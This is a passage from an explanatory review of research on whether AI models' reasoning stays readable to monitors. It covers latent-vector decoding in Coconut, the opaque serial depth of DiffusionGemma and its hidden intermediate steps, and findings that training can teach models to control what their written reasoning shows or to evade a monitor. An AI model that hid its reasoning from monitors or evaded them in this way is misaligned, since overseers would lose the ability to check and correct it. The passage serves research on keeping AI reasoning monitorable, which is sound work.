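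Decoding also worked far less well when the answer was wrong, which is when a person most needs an explanation. The search found a correct solution in only 24% to 36% of these cases. The low rate is not surprising by itself, because a model that makes a mistake may never have represented the correct steps.

A second test, which doesn't need a known solution, gave more worrying results. It constructs a possible step from the decoded numbers, changes one number in the question, and checks whether the decoded result changes to match. If the question has 4 crosswords instead of 3, for example, the decoded 30 should become 40. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the test confirmed a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one check out of three, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. So the model's own mistaken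 reasoning was also harder to read, perhaps because the model had skipped steps.

Finding a number in a vector doesn't prove that the model uses it. When Chang and colleagues made small edits that pushed an early vector towards the correct answer, the model's answer changed in 21.5% to 24.1% of cases. They conclude that the vectors are faithful representations of reasoning steps. But removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95%. These results suggest that the model could often answer without the latent steps, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe found for logic.

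### An audit of DiffusionGemma

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues asked similar questions about a much larger model, Google DeepMind's 26-billion-parameter DiffusionGemma. Like Steerling-8B, it is a diffusion model. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times.

Two things pass from one revision to the next: the current tokens, which people can read, and a vector for each position. If $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model gives token $v$ at position $i$, and $e_v$ is that token's embedding, the vector is

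$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\, e_v.$$

If the model assigns 60% probability to "8" and 40% to "9", it passes on a mixture of their embeddings. Training with a relaxation uses mixtures like this, but DiffusionGemma also uses them when it generates text.

The model's opaque serial depth depends on whether these mixtures count as readable. If they don't, all 48 revisions form one unbroken chain of up to 608,016 operations, 28.6 times the depth of Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which shortens the chain to about a third of that length. If the mixtures do count, the chain ends at each revision, and the depth is only 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

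To decide between these, Engels and colleagues kept only the tokens in the mixtures with a probability above 3% and flattened the rest. The model did just as well on tests of coding, maths and science, so it doesn't need information hidden among the improbable tokens. Removing the remainder from Steerling-8B tested its concept layer in the same way. In Engels and colleagues' mixtures, over 85% of the remaining tokens were the final word at that position or a nearby one, or a word with a similar meaning, so the mixtures are mostly guesses at the coming text.

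A person who sees only the finished text can still miss a step. In one experiment, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It first wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the finished text omits a digit that was needed for the answer. The model can also revise an early answer after writing the reasoning that follows it, so the order of the text doesn't show the order of the computation.

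DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well on tests in which a monitor infers facts about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. Engels and colleagues caution that this may not hold for later models. DiffusionGemma's vectors are close to word embeddings by design, and heavy training on correct answers alone could make them harder to read.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule. A step counts as readable only if the model learned to produce it by imitating human-understandable material, and if its possible outputs are still the original tokens. Mixtures of tokens don't qualify, so DiffusionGemma would probably get the higher figure. Usefully, a developer can apply the rule before training a model. But it measures how much hidden reasoning a design allows, not how clear the text is, so written reasoning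 would still count as readable even if later training had turned it into gibberish.

### Better pretraining, less need to write

Even ordinary transformers are becoming less dependent on written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower pretraining loss are better at reasoning without writing anything down, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect indicators, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

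Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers believe OpenAI's commercial model Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

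This trend also weakens the case for Markovian training. The method can still force the text to contain enough information to reach the answer. But the reason to believe that the written steps produced the answer was that the model couldn't solve the problem while reading it, and better pretraining lets models solve more problems that way.

Further training may offset some of this. The method in Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output, whereas Viteri's reward depends on the correct answer. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because training had shortened it or taught the model to evade a monitor. The reasoning became easier to monitor in all three.
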